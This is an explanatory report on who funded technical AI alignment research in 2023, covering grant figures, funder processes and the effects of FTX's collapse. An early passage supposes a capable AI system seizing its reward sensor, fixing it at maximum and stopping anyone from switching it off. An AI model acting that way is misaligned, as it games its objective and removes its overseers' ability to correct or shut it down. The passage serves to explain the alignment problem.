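# Funding for technical AI alignment research in 2023: who paid, who went without, and how large the shortfall was

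## What is technical alignment research, and how is it paid for?

Technical alignment research is scientific and engineering work on making AI systems pursue what their designers intend. It differs from policy work, which deals with laws, standards and the conduct of companies and states. Much of it responds to AI x-risk, the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some alignment researchers work for AI companies. Many others depend, directly or through an intermediary, on a few wealthy donors.

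In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), Daniel Dewey framed the problem as whether AI systems will reliably do what people want. At the time, Dewey ran the AI programme at Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the field's largest funder, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. His colleague Holden Karnofsky gave an example of the problem in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, such as the score in an Atari game. A far more capable system, acting outside a game, might find that it can seize the sensor that reports the reward, fix it at the maximum, and stop anyone from switching the system off. This would formally solve the task, but it might never show up in testing, because the system couldn't do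 it without enough ability and access.

Some researchers try to design systems that lack this incentive. Others work on learning people's values from their behaviour, detecting when a system is in conditions unlike those it was trained in, or making a model's inner workings understandable.

### What the work costs

The current terms at MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors, show the kinds of expense involved. For the twelve-week programme that starts in January 2027, MATS offers each fellow a stipend of $6,400 a month. On the technical tracks it adds up to $16,000 a month for computing, which mostly means renting the specialised chips that run and train AI models. MATS also provides housing, meals, travel and an office in Berkeley or London. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* puts the stipend for the full twelve weeks at $19,200. The full computing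 allowance would be two and a half times that amount.

Theoretical work is cheaper. John Wentworth, who worked alone on mathematical questions, reported in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) that he would make about $90,000 that year. By contrast, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), an early survey of budgets, assumed that a company spent $300,000 a year on each safety researcher, including overheads and computing.

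### Four ways to earn a living at it

AI companies pay their alignment researchers ordinary salaries out of investment and revenue. Their safety teams began very small. According to the 2017 survey, Google DeepMind had three to four full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, most of whom had just joined.

Nonprofit research organisations also employ staff, but must first raise the money from donors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley was the largest technical group of that period, with seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million. That is $250,000 per fellow, though the budget also covered everything else the institute did.

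University posts range from doctoral places to professorships, and salaries come from the university, government grants or philanthropy. Universities have often lacked equipment. A university researcher commenting on Charlie Steiner's *How to turn money into AI safety?* (2021) wrote that academic safety labs had no large clusters of chips and no research engineers, and that some projects had been on hold for more than a year.

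The remaining route is a personal grant, which funds an independent researcher with no employer or university post. Wentworth left a job as a data scientist in late 2018 and received his first grant about a year later. He described the life with enthusiasm, saying that an application took him about a day to write, an answer came in about a month, and he set his own agenda. He also warned that it comes with the usual demands of self-employment.

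These funding routes overlap. A personal grant can pay for a desk in someone else's laboratory, and a doctoral student on a university stipend may also hold a philanthropic grant.

### From a donor to a researcher

A funder is an organization that gives out money, and a grantmaker is a person who investigates proposals and decides or recommends which to fund. There may be several of each between a donor and a researcher.

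In 2021 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $675,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grants paid for mainly by him, to another funder, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). The LTFF takes donations and makes small grants, many of them to individuals. James Bernardi applied to it for eight months' salary to work on technical safety with a doctoral candidate at Oxford. Evan Hubinger, a grantmaker at the fund, thought Bernardi's engineering background was solid and saw a reasonable chance that the project would work out. Bernardi received $28,320. *July 2021*, the fund managers' grant report for that month (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021), lists 18 grants worth $982,469 in total. Tallinn's gift equalled about two-thirds of that total, but the LTFF pools its donations, so nobody can say whose money reached Bernardi.

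Open Philanthropy has more often given money to organisations, which used it to pay salaries, than to individuals. *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, noted that Open Philanthropy often could not pursue small grants to individuals. That left the smaller funds to support most of the people without an employer.

### Why donors came first

The field grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), the movement began with people asking how to spend money to do the most good, so donors were central from the start. Many members also came to hold longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, since most of the people who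 will ever live may live then. The LTFF, which is named after that idea, aims to improve the long-term trajectory of civilisation, above all by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI and pandemics (Linch, *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, 2023). An effective altruist who is also a longtermist has a reason to pay for research on a danger that may be decades away and that no customer is asking anyone to fix.

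Few other funders supported this work in 2016. Karnofsky found that year that most organisations working on these risks had ties to effective altruism, and that their staff overlapped little with mainstream machine learning. Academic computer science gave researchers little incentive to take up the subject. Some government funders were interested but seemed to operate under heavy constraints. Elon Musk had paid for most of a $10 million grant programme at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, but had since turned to OpenAI. Karnofsky had a stake in showing that the field was neglected, because he was arguing for his own organisation's new programme, but the budgets support his claim.

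| Year | Estimated spending | Main source of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Almost all work at MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | Growth at MIRI; first company researchers |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | Future of Life Institute grants; larger company teams |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million | New university centres |

These figures come from *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* and cover strategy and outreach as well as technical work, so they overstate spending on alignment research. They leave out mainstream computer science that may have been relevant. Some of the growth also came from researchers changing employers. When a researcher left a poorly funded nonprofit for OpenAI, their estimated cost could rise tenfold without a matching rise in output. Even allowing for large errors, the whole field cost less in 2016 than a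 medium-sized university department.

For the years after 2017, the broad estimates cover effective altruism as a whole, including global health and animal welfare. 80,000 Hours put the movement's giving at roughly $160 million in 2015 and $420 million a year by early 2020, about 60 per cent of it through Open Philanthropy. Very little of this reached individuals. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), another LTFF grant report, put the fund's 2020 spending across all subjects at $1.4 million.

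### Bars, margins and constraints

Whether a field is short of money depends on what its funders are willing to pay for. The funding bar is how good a funder must judge a proposal to be before making a grant.

Suppose a funder has $1 million and receives 30 proposals, each costing $100,000, which its staff score out of ten.

| Usual bar | Proposals that clear it | Cost of funding them | Position with $1 million |
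|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | $2.0 million | $1.0 million short |
| 8 | 6 | $0.6 million | $0.4 million left over |

A funder is funding-constrained when it has more proposals above its usual bar than money to pay for them, and talent-constrained when it has more money than people or projects it thinks worth funding. The same funder, with the same applicants and money, could be funding-constrained if its bar is a minimum score of 5 and talent-constrained if its bar is 8. People who disagree about which constraint applies may only be disagreeing about where the bar should be.

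The funder with the lower bar can pay for only its ten best proposals. If the tenth scores 7, the funder's bar has in practice risen from 5 to 7. The eleventh proposal is then the marginal grant, the one the funder would make only if it had more money. A prospective donor should care most about that proposal, since the better ones will be funded anyway. In the LTFF's July 2021 report, for example, Hubinger called a $100,000 grant "quite marginal". It let an employee of a Johns Hopkins laboratory go half-time to take a doctorate at a university with little name recognition elsewhere. In the grant's favour, the laboratory required a doctorate of anyone who wanted to lead a safety project.

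Now suppose the funder has $2 million and a bar of 5, but its staff have time to investigate only 15 of the 30 proposals. If ten of those pass, $1 million goes unspent while ten good proposals go unread. This funder is grantmaker-constrained, meaning it has money and good proposals but too few people to evaluate them. The 2019 forum post *EA is vetting-constrained* used an early name for this condition in its title.

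These conditions can occur together. 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* (2018) reported that several organisations in its survey were short of neither money nor skills, and suggested that management capacity was a likelier limit. It also explained why higher pay is not a simple fix for a shortage of people. If an organisation with ten equally paid staff gives everyone a 10 per cent raise to attract one more person, the raises add up to a full salary, so the new hire in effect costs double. A talent shortage also does not make jobs easy to get, because the scarce skills are usually a narrow set that most able applicants lack.

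### The belief that money was plentiful

Until 2022, people who advised donors and researchers commonly thought the field had more money than good projects. 80,000 Hours wrote in 2015 that major funders, including billionaires, wanted to support safety researchers but did not think there was enough talent. When the Future of Life Institute distributed Musk's $10 million, Open Philanthropy added $1 million, which it estimated would fund the remaining high-quality proposals.

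Confidence peaked in the summer of 2021, when 80,000 Hours estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism and described a "funding overhang", an excess of money over the people able to use it. It illustrated the overhang with numbers it called "semi-made-up". Donors with $50 billion could spend 2 per cent, or $1 billion, every year without shrinking the total. If the movement had 7,500 people and donors employed 30 per cent of them at $100,000 each, wages would come to $225 million, leaving $775 million a year with nobody to spend it on. The same calculation for 2015 gave an overhang of $125 million. 80,000 Hours concluded that finding one more suitable grantmaker, research leader or founder was worth more than finding a new donor giving $3 million a year, and often more than finding one giving $10 million.

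Wentworth also told postgraduates and adjunct professors in 2021 that they could probably earn more as independent alignment researchers, because the field's main grantmaker complained of having too few good projects to fund. In *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023), he recalled from conversations with grantmakers that they had generally been able to fund everyone they found promising, with money left over.

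Steiner disagreed that the field was short of able people, and thought it lacked training places, research groups to hire them, and grantmakers with time to look closely at unknown applicants. One reader proposed giving out far more money with far less checking. The objection was that nobody had a reliable measure of good alignment work, so this would reward people for looking good to funders. Another reader answered that rejection does the same damage, since every refused applicant starts guessing what funders want to hear. Neither side had data, and whether less checking would be better depends on how often a grantmaker can recognise good work in advance.

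The LTFF's own accounts are hard to reconcile with this belief. In March 2021 the fund's chair, Asya Bergal, wrote in *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now* that it was about to spend most of its balance. It had 129 applications, expected to approve 20 to 30, and was on track to grant $1.5 million to $2 million, at least three times as much as in any of its previous five rounds. Soon afterwards EA Funds reported a "funding gap" and a request to the SFF for $1 million to $1.5 million. By the summer, the fund had received Tallinn's $675,000 through the SFF.

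A fund that served individuals was looking for a million dollars in the same year that the career advisers at 80,000 Hours counted $46 billion. Both could be true because the $46 billion was donors' wealth, most of it in company shares, and they were giving away only about 1 per cent of it a year. More than a third, $16.5 billion, was the estimated fortune of the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. 80,000 Hours had warned its readers that the exchange could easily lose 80 per cent of its value in a market crash.

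## Who paid for alignment research in 2023, and how much?

After FTX collapsed, nearly all the philanthropic money for AI safety came from Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who gives mainly through the SFF. The most detailed count of what they and others spent in 2023 is Stephen McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (2023). He published it in July 2023 and revised it until January 2025, by which time he had full-year figures for 2023 and 2024.

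He went through the funders' public grant databases and added up the grants he considered AI safety. Companies and universities publish no such lists, so he made rough estimates for them. He defined AI safety as work on reducing risks from advanced AI, such as existential risk, and left out subjects like bias, privacy and job losses. He included policy research, so his totals are larger than spending on technical alignment research.

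| Source | 2023 spending | Share of the three funders | Share of everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $46 million | 57% | 37% |
| SFF | $30 million | 37% | 24% |
| LTFF | $4.3 million | 5% | 3% |
| AI companies | $32 million | | 26% |
| Universities | $11 million | | 9% |
| **Total** | **$123.3 million** | **$80.3 million** | |

The funders' amounts come from the later version of *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. Open Philanthropy and the SFF together supplied 95 per cent of the money from the three funders, and 62 per cent of the total including companies and universities. The 95 per cent figure matters more to grant seekers, because people outside a company could not apply for a share of its safety team's budget. The table omits a few million dollars from individual donors and several programmes that companies and governments announced during the year.

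A commenter from FAR AI, an alignment research nonprofit, wrote under *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that most people's funding came directly or indirectly from Open Philanthropy. The commenter thought Open Philanthropy handled its power carefully but still considered the dependence unhealthy.

### The company and university estimates

To estimate what companies spent, McAleese asked what their safety teams would cost if they were nonprofits:

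annual cost = number of safety researchers × median salary × 2

The doubling covers an employer's costs besides salaries. Payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions add about 30 per cent, and offices, travel and computing add more. McAleese checked two nonprofits' tax returns and found that total spending was 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, an alignment laboratory in Berkeley. He settled on 2 as a rule of thumb.

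| Company | Safety researchers | Median salary | Cost per person | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6–15 million |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $2.9–20 million |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6.2–32 million |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.2–5.5 million |

Conjecture was a start-up with $25 million of venture capital. McAleese entered the ranges into Guesstimate, a tool that repeatedly draws random values from each range and combines the results. This gave an estimate of $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. That range is narrower than the last column's total ($12 million to $73 million) because all four companies are unlikely to be at the same extreme at once.

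The midpoints of the team sizes add up to 60 people, and multiplying each midpoint by that team's cost per person gives a total of $30.5 million. The $600,000 per person used for Anthropic should be $720,000, which is double its median salary. Correcting this would add about $3 million to the total.

The estimate is uncertain because the team sizes are guesses and the total depends heavily on the multiplier. It would be about $26 million with MIRI's ratio and about $53 million with Redwood's. McAleese thought his figure was probably too low, because a company like OpenAI spends far more on computing than a nonprofit does. It is also hard to decide which employees to count. One of his examples of a company's contribution to safety is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, but OpenAI also used this method to make its products more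 useful.

The university figure is the least reliable. McAleese's lower bound, which counts only academics connected with effective altruism, was $220,000 a year, and his upper bound was $64 million. His best guess was $1 million, to which he added $10 million for 2023 from a new programme at the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds university research.

Another forum post, which McAleese discusses, argued that universities contributed about as much as effective altruists did. Computer scientists do a great deal of work on making models transparent and robust, so the sum is large even after a heavy discount for relevance. McAleese thought that most academic groups working directly on AI safety were funded by Open Philanthropy and similar donors, so counting them as a university contribution would count the same money twice. The disagreement is mostly about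 whether related research counts. If it does, and universities matched the three funders' $80 million, Open Philanthropy's share of the total falls from 37 to about 24 per cent, though the university money would not have helped alignment researchers looking for grants.

### Open Philanthropy

Moskovitz and Tuna fund most of Open Philanthropy's grants through their foundation, Good Ventures. AI was a small part of what they funded. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Alexander Berger (2024) put annual giving for all causes at more than $750 million, nearly double that of two years before. McAleese's $46 million would be about 6 per cent of that.

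A run of 21 grants listed under "potential risks from advanced AI" in Good Ventures' *Grants Database*, dated March to June 2023, adds up to $37.6 million. About $14.0 million of this, or 37 per cent, went to technical research or to offices and training for the people doing it. Grants of $5.3 million to Redwood Research and $5 million to the NSF programme made up nearly three-quarters of the technical money. The rest included $1.5 million to start Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, and much smaller sums such as $140,000 for alignment research at the University of Utah.

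Another $4.0 million went to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that does research, advocacy and field-building. Counting all of that money as technical would raise the share to 48 per cent.

The remaining $19.6 million paid for other kinds of work. Epoch, which studies trends in AI, received $6.9 million. RAND, a policy think tank, received $5.5 million, and the forecasting site Metaculus and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) received $3 million each. RAND got a further $10.5 million in October, which its president, Jason Matheny, could spend as he chose. None of that went to alignment research. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, he put it into a policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for the study of China and research for policymakers.

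Open Philanthropy's AI grants dated 2023 total at least $54 million, including the October gift to RAND and a few other grants from the last months of the year, such as $2.6 million for interpretability research at the nonprofit Eleuther AI. That is at least $8 million more than McAleese's figure for the whole year. He may have used the database before Open Philanthropy had published everything, or he may have left out some of the policy grants. Leaving out the RAND gift alone would more than explain the difference.

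Some spending that helped alignment researchers does not appear under the AI heading. Good Ventures recorded $3 million under global catastrophic risks for Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley where many of these researchers worked, and $5.6 million under effective altruism for the career advisers at 80,000 Hours. The AI heading therefore omits some of the support that technical research depended on, and it also includes spending on things other than technical research.

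### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The SFF, by contrast, describes itself as a "virtual fund", meaning that it collects and evaluates applications so that donors can decide where to give. It began in 2019 with about $2 million from Tallinn, given through another charity. In 2023 it ran two rounds, with the Future of Life Institute as a second, much smaller donor.

Six people, called recommenders, evaluated applications in each round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) explains the procedure:

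1. Each recommender states how valuable each further dollar would be to each applicant. A recommender might value a laboratory's first $200,000 highly, because it keeps the staff employed, and the next $200,000 much less.
2. An algorithm goes round the recommenders in turn, allotting money according to what each of them values most.
3. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their numbers.
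4. The donors decide how far to trust each recommender, and can adjust the final amounts.

The SFF designed its process so that one enthusiastic recommender can be enough to get a project funded, even if the others are lukewarm. This suits unusual projects and makes the resulting list of grants unusual too.

The first round recommended about $20.5 million. ARC Evals, a team that tests whether AI models have dangerous abilities, received $3.2 million, and FAR AI received $3.1 million in two grants. But $1.2 million went to a group that studies how to feed people after a global disaster, another $1.2 million to the prediction site Manifold Markets, and $700,000 to a Harvard laboratory's research on cell division. McAleese counted about $13 million of the round as AI safety. A stricter count of only ARC Evals, FAR AI, Redwood Research, Ought and two university research groups gives $8.7 million,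 or 42 per cent of the round, but leaves out several groups that did some technical work alongside other things.

In the second round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) accepted applications from for-profit companies for the first time. The SFF (2023) put the total at $21.3 million, of which $9.6 million came through Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme with its own recommenders whose main donor was also Tallinn. Lightspeed made many grants to individuals, some as small as $1,000. The SFF's recommenders saw Lightspeed's decisions before making their own, so that nobody would get too much by applying to both.

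Lightspeed probably also explains the disagreement over the SFF's total. The two rounds add up to about $42 million, but the SFF's own chart shows $33 million for all causes in 2023, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). That is close to the total without Lightspeed. McAleese's $30 million for AI safety includes Lightspeed, so it should be compared with the $42 million, which puts AI safety's share at roughly 70 per cent. Comparing it with the $33 million would wrongly give about 90 per cent.

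Even the larger total omits some of Tallinn's gifts. He gave about $44 million for the year, and his largest gift, $2.8 million for the Cooperative AI Foundation, is in neither of the SFF's lists.

### The largest recipients

Together, the two funders' records show where the money was concentrated. The Open Philanthropy amounts are minimums because they include only grants dated 2023.

| Recipient | Main work | Open Philanthropy | SFF and Lightspeed | Total |
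|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Policy | $16.0 million | | $16.0 million |
| Epoch | Trends in AI | $6.9 million | | $6.9 million |
| Center for AI Safety | Research and advocacy | $5.9 million | $0.9 million | $6.8 million |
| Redwood Research | Technical | $5.3 million | $1.1 million | $6.4 million |
| National Science Foundation | Technical, at universities | $5.0 million | | $5.0 million |
| FAR AI | Technical | $0.8 million | $4.0 million | $4.8 million |
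| GovAI | Policy | $3.0 million | $0.3 million | $3.3 million |
| ARC Evals | Testing models | | $3.2 million | $3.2 million |
| Apollo Research | Testing models | $1.5 million | $0.9 million | $2.4 million |

Some organizations with two funders still depended mostly on one. Redwood got more than four-fifths of its total from Open Philanthropy, and FAR AI got about the same proportion from the SFF. Either would have been in trouble if its main donor had stopped giving. The Center for AI Safety faced that problem in October 2023, when Open Philanthropy gave it a $1.9 million "exit grant" to cover about a year of operations while it found other support.

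The two funders together spent between $35 million and $44 million on technical work, if the shares from spring 2023 held for all of Open Philanthropy's AI grants and the share from the SFF's first round held for its second. This is a rough extrapolation, since a single large grant can change a funder's mix for the year, but it suggests that technical research received about half of the $80 million that McAleese counted.

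### Money counted twice, or in the wrong year

McAleese counts each grant in the year the funder awarded it, even if the money has to last much longer. In 2021 Open Philanthropy awarded $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Spread evenly, that grant would add $2.2 million to the 2023 total, but McAleese counts all of it in 2021.

The date of an award can also differ from the date the funder reports paying it. Open Philanthropy awarded the Center for AI Safety $5.16 million in November 2022 and $4.03 million in April 2023. According to Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which compiles US tax filings, Good Ventures reported two grants to the centre for 2023 worth a total of $9.19 million, exactly the sum of the two awards. Moving the November grant into 2023 would lower Open Philanthropy's 2022 total from $73 million to about $68 million and raise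 its 2023 total from $46 million to about $51 million. The fall between the two years would then be 25 per cent instead of 37 per cent.

The LTFF received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 and granted $6.67 million across all its subjects. McAleese left Open Philanthropy's gifts to the LTFF out of Open Philanthropy's total. This avoids counting the same dollars twice, but it makes the LTFF look more independent than it was. If Open Philanthropy supplied the same proportion of every LTFF grant, it paid for about $2 million of the fund's $4.3 million for AI safety, and its true share of the three funders' spending was closer to 60 per cent than 57.

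McAleese mentions no similar correction for the SFF, which recommended about $760,000 for the LTFF in its second round. Some of the NSF programme's money may also be counted twice, in Open Philanthropy's row of the table and in the row for universities, because Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of the programme's $20 million over two years.

None of these corrections changes the broad picture. For instance, replacing McAleese's $46 million with the $54 million in dated grants leaves the top two donors' share at 95 per cent.

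### Did funding fall by 30 per cent?

When McAleese first published his overview in mid-2023, he projected that the major funders would spend about 30 per cent less on AI safety that year than in 2022, with Open Philanthropy giving about $50 million.

Vilhelm Skoglund and a co-author, who were surveying funders that autumn, thought this was too pessimistic about Open Philanthropy. They had counted about $36 million in public grants from January to July. At that rate, the year's total would be roughly $60 million, not counting grants that Open Philanthropy had made but not yet published. They also cited a job advertisement that mentioned an aim of distributing more than $100 million a year. But they agreed with McAleese that total spending would probably be lower than in 2022.

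McAleese later put grants from the FTX Future Fund, the FTX founders' grantmaking body, at about $20 million for February to June 2022 and about $32 million for February to August. He warned that the total could be too high if the fund never paid many of these grants.

| Funder | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $73 million | $46 million |
| SFF | $7 million | $30 million |
| LTFF | $5 million | $4.3 million |
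| FTX Future Fund | $20–32 million | $0 |
| **Total** | **$105–117 million** | **$80.3 million** |

On these numbers, spending fell by 24 to 31 per cent, so the projection was about right. Excluding FTX, the fall was 6 per cent, because the SFF's growth offset most of the drop at Open Philanthropy.

The grant records also give Skoglund and his co-author considerable support. Using the $54 million in dated grants puts the overall fall at between 16 and 25 per cent, and Open Philanthropy's total closer to their estimate than the $46 million figure does. But the real fall could be larger if McAleese missed some AI grants in 2022. The SFF gave roughly $18 million to all causes that year, and he classed only $7 million of it as AI safety, a far smaller share than in 2023. It seems safe to say that the major funders spent less in 2023, probably by between a sixth and a third.

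The total can stay nearly the same while individual donors' spending changes. In McAleese's figures for 2024, the same three funders spent $80.8 million, almost exactly what they had spent in 2023, but Open Philanthropy's part had risen to $63.6 million and the SFF's had dropped to $13.2 million. The SFF's drop is uncertain, since McAleese found $19.9 million in SFF grants for all causes in 2024, while the SFF's own chart has $41 million.

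## Why did money become scarce after November 2022?

The loss of the FTX Future Fund accounts for at least four-fifths of the fall in the major funders' AI safety spending between 2022 and 2023. But it can't fully explain the shortage, because the fund had opened only in February 2022, and before then grantmakers were saying they had money left over. Losing the fund nine months later would alone have put researchers roughly back where they started. Open Philanthropy had also become more selective, and more people were asking for money.

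### What the Future Fund gave

Forbes estimated FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune at $24 billion in mid-2022, according to *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* (2022). The Future Fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion, according to the EA Forum's *Future Fund* page.

By the end of June 2022, the Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) lists 76 of these, worth $20 million, under artificial intelligence. McAleese uses this $20 million as the lower of his two figures for the fund. His higher figure, $32 million, counts the AI safety grants in the fund's public database up to 1 August 2022. He left out later grants because grantees were most likely to have to return money received after 11 August.

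Both figures leave out the fund's last few months and may include unpaid grants, so neither is a good measure of the money that reached researchers.

| How the fund chose its AI grants, to June 2022 | Number | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call for applications | 15 | $5 million |
| Staff's own choice | 1 | about $4 million |

The last row is the total minus the other two. Regranting means giving chosen individuals a budget to make grants on their own judgement. The Future Fund had more than 100 regrantors, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. Its staff checked their proposals mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved them within 72 hours.

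Many of these grants were small. More than 20 university students received between $3,000 and $20,000 for summer research and study, mostly in AI safety, and Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for AI safety research. Across all causes, 110 of the 168 regrants were under $50,000 each and totaled only about $2 million, so the dollar totals are a poor guide to how many people had relied on the fund. Open Philanthropy also made small grants to individuals, but its median AI safety grant in 2022 was $239,000, according to a reply to *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*.

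### Grants that never arrived, or that nobody dared to spend

The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022. They wrote in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

Some grantees had received their money but were afraid to use it. Open Philanthropy's managing counsel, who posts as Molly, explained why in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022). In a clawback, the people administering a bankrupt company can demand the return of some past payments and share the money among its creditors. The most common kind covers payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, here from about 11 August. Another kind reaches back two years, but is harder to prove because it rests on an allegation that the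 company moved money to keep it from creditors. The Future Fund was less than a year old, so every grant it had paid fell within the two years.

Molly expected that FTX's administrators would probably ask for recent grants back. One commenter had gathered from other lawyers that such claims were very unlikely to apply to grantees. Another pointed out that demand letters cost little to send, whether or not the claims would succeed. A careful organisation therefore had reason to leave the money unspent, which had much the same effect on its work as never receiving it.

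People with a binding promise of money could file a claim, but only as unsecured creditors, and it was unclear whether anything would be left for them.

In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees the Future Fund had never paid and from those who wanted to set their grants aside. It warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of the applications, and a staff member added that Open Philanthropy did not expect to insure grantees against clawbacks. Nonlinear, a small AI safety funder, offered affected grantees less than $10,000 each, partly from its staff's own money.

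The fear of clawbacks turned out to be reasonable. In October 2023 FTX asked the court for a subpoena for information about at least $6.5 million that it had transferred to the Center for AI Safety the year before, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). By 2024 FTX's administrators had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits of all kinds, an average of no more than $1.4 million each, without suing anyone, according to Molly's *FTX Examiner Report*. The administrators had started with the largest donations, but Molly also knew of many people who had received letters about grants of less than $50,000. The deadline for claims did not pass until November 2024, according to Molly's *The FTX Bankruptcy Statute of Limitations Has Expired* (2025), and grantees in some other countries could still face claims under local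 law.

### Why Open Philanthropy raised its bar

Falling share prices affected Open Philanthropy before FTX collapsed. It revised its spending plans midway through 2022 and eventually gave $350 million, rather than the planned $500 million, to charities recommended by GiveWell, a global health evaluator. Berger (2023), in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, blamed the stock market and reported that Open Philanthropy's available assets had lost almost half their value over the year. The losses made Open Philanthropy more cautious about the future, but its grants for all causes still rose from about $400 million in 2021 to more than $650 million in 2022.

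On the day the Future Fund's staff resigned, Karnofsky (2022) announced in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that Open Philanthropy would raise its bar for longtermist grants. He expected people who had relied on FTX to apply to Open Philanthropy instead, so it would have to fund a smaller share of the proposals it considered. Its own capital had also fallen, partly because Meta's share price had dropped. He expected both the longtermist community and Open Philanthropy's spending to keep growing.

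Karnofsky paused most new commitments in AI, biosecurity and effective altruism community-building while he and his colleagues worked out how far to raise the bar. They continued to honour existing commitments and to make some urgent grants. The pause ended around the turn of the year. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, described how they had set the new bar:

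1. They ranked nearly all the longtermist grants that Open Philanthropy had made in the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funders. Of any two grants, the one they would keep if they could make only one ranked higher.
2. They estimated how much they could spend each year without running out of money for 20 to 50 years. If investments earn 5 per cent a year after inflation, spending about 8 per cent of the starting capital each year uses it up in 20 years, and spending 5.5 per cent uses it up in 50. On $1 billion, that is $80 million or $55 million a year.
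3. They divided the ranked grants into tiers and chose a cut-off that gave a sustainable rate of spending. They would fund everything in the top four tiers, and grants in the fifth under certain conditions, such as not taking too long to investigate.

About 40 per cent of the money Open Philanthropy had granted in those 18 months would have qualified for the top four tiers, and about 70 per cent for the top five. Karnofsky's best single estimate was that 55 per cent would have cleared the new bar. These percentages cover all longtermist grants, and he gave no separate figure for AI.

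Under the new policy, Open Philanthropy's longtermist spending could roughly double before it would be on course to use up the capital in about 20 years. The funder still had money and was choosing how fast to spend it, partly because it assumed that the number of good proposals would grow faster than its capital over the next few years.

Some readers thought this was the wrong time to be careful. A commenter, Jakob, argued that Open Philanthropy had long lacked good projects ready for funding, and now had many that competent people had already checked and started. Jakob added that a temporary increase in spending would keep the projects' founders from giving up on the field. James Ozden replied that the Future Fund had probably judged these projects against a lower bar, and that some might never find another funder. He suggested three-month grants to help people move on.

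It is hard to tell how low the Future Fund's bar was. The fund rejected 96 per cent of the more than 1,700 applications to its open call, although proposals clearly within its main interests did much better. Its staff deferred to regrantors, but thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80 per cent of the regrants, by value, on their own judgment. Karnofsky and his colleagues had ranked some of FTX's grants alongside their own, which could have helped to settle the question, but he published percentages only for Open Philanthropy's grants.

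Smaller donors may have cut back too. Linch and calebp (2023) reported in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* that donations to the LTFF had been low. They thought much of this was probably due to the FTX crash, which had left other organisations looking for money as well, and guessed that weak technology shares and cryptocurrency prices also contributed. They had no figures to separate these causes. By mid-2023, Meta's shares were at their highest price since January 2022, so if share prices were still reducing donations that August, the effect was probably delayed.

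### More people asking

The growth in demand is less well documented than the loss of money. The LTFF received 211 applications in 2020 and 878 in the year to March 2023, but it had switched from three application rounds a year to accepting applications at any time, which would have raised the number anyway. About two-thirds of the year to March 2023 was also before FTX collapsed.

Part of the increase probably came from the Future Fund. One reply to *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* argued that FTX's money, and the promise of more, had drawn people into the field and launched projects that then needed other funders. This is plausible given the fund's own records, which show that its regrantors had made more than 30 grants for training or changing careers by June 2022. Anyone living on a grant of a few months would have needed another by 2023, though there is no count of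 how many of these grantees applied elsewhere.

Training programmes added applicants. Oliver Habryka, an LTFF fund manager, wrote in August 2023 that many MATS participants were applying to continue the research they had begun there. He thought their applications were better than usual, and most of the applicants could not wait long for an answer. This was his impression from reading the applications, and he gave no numbers.

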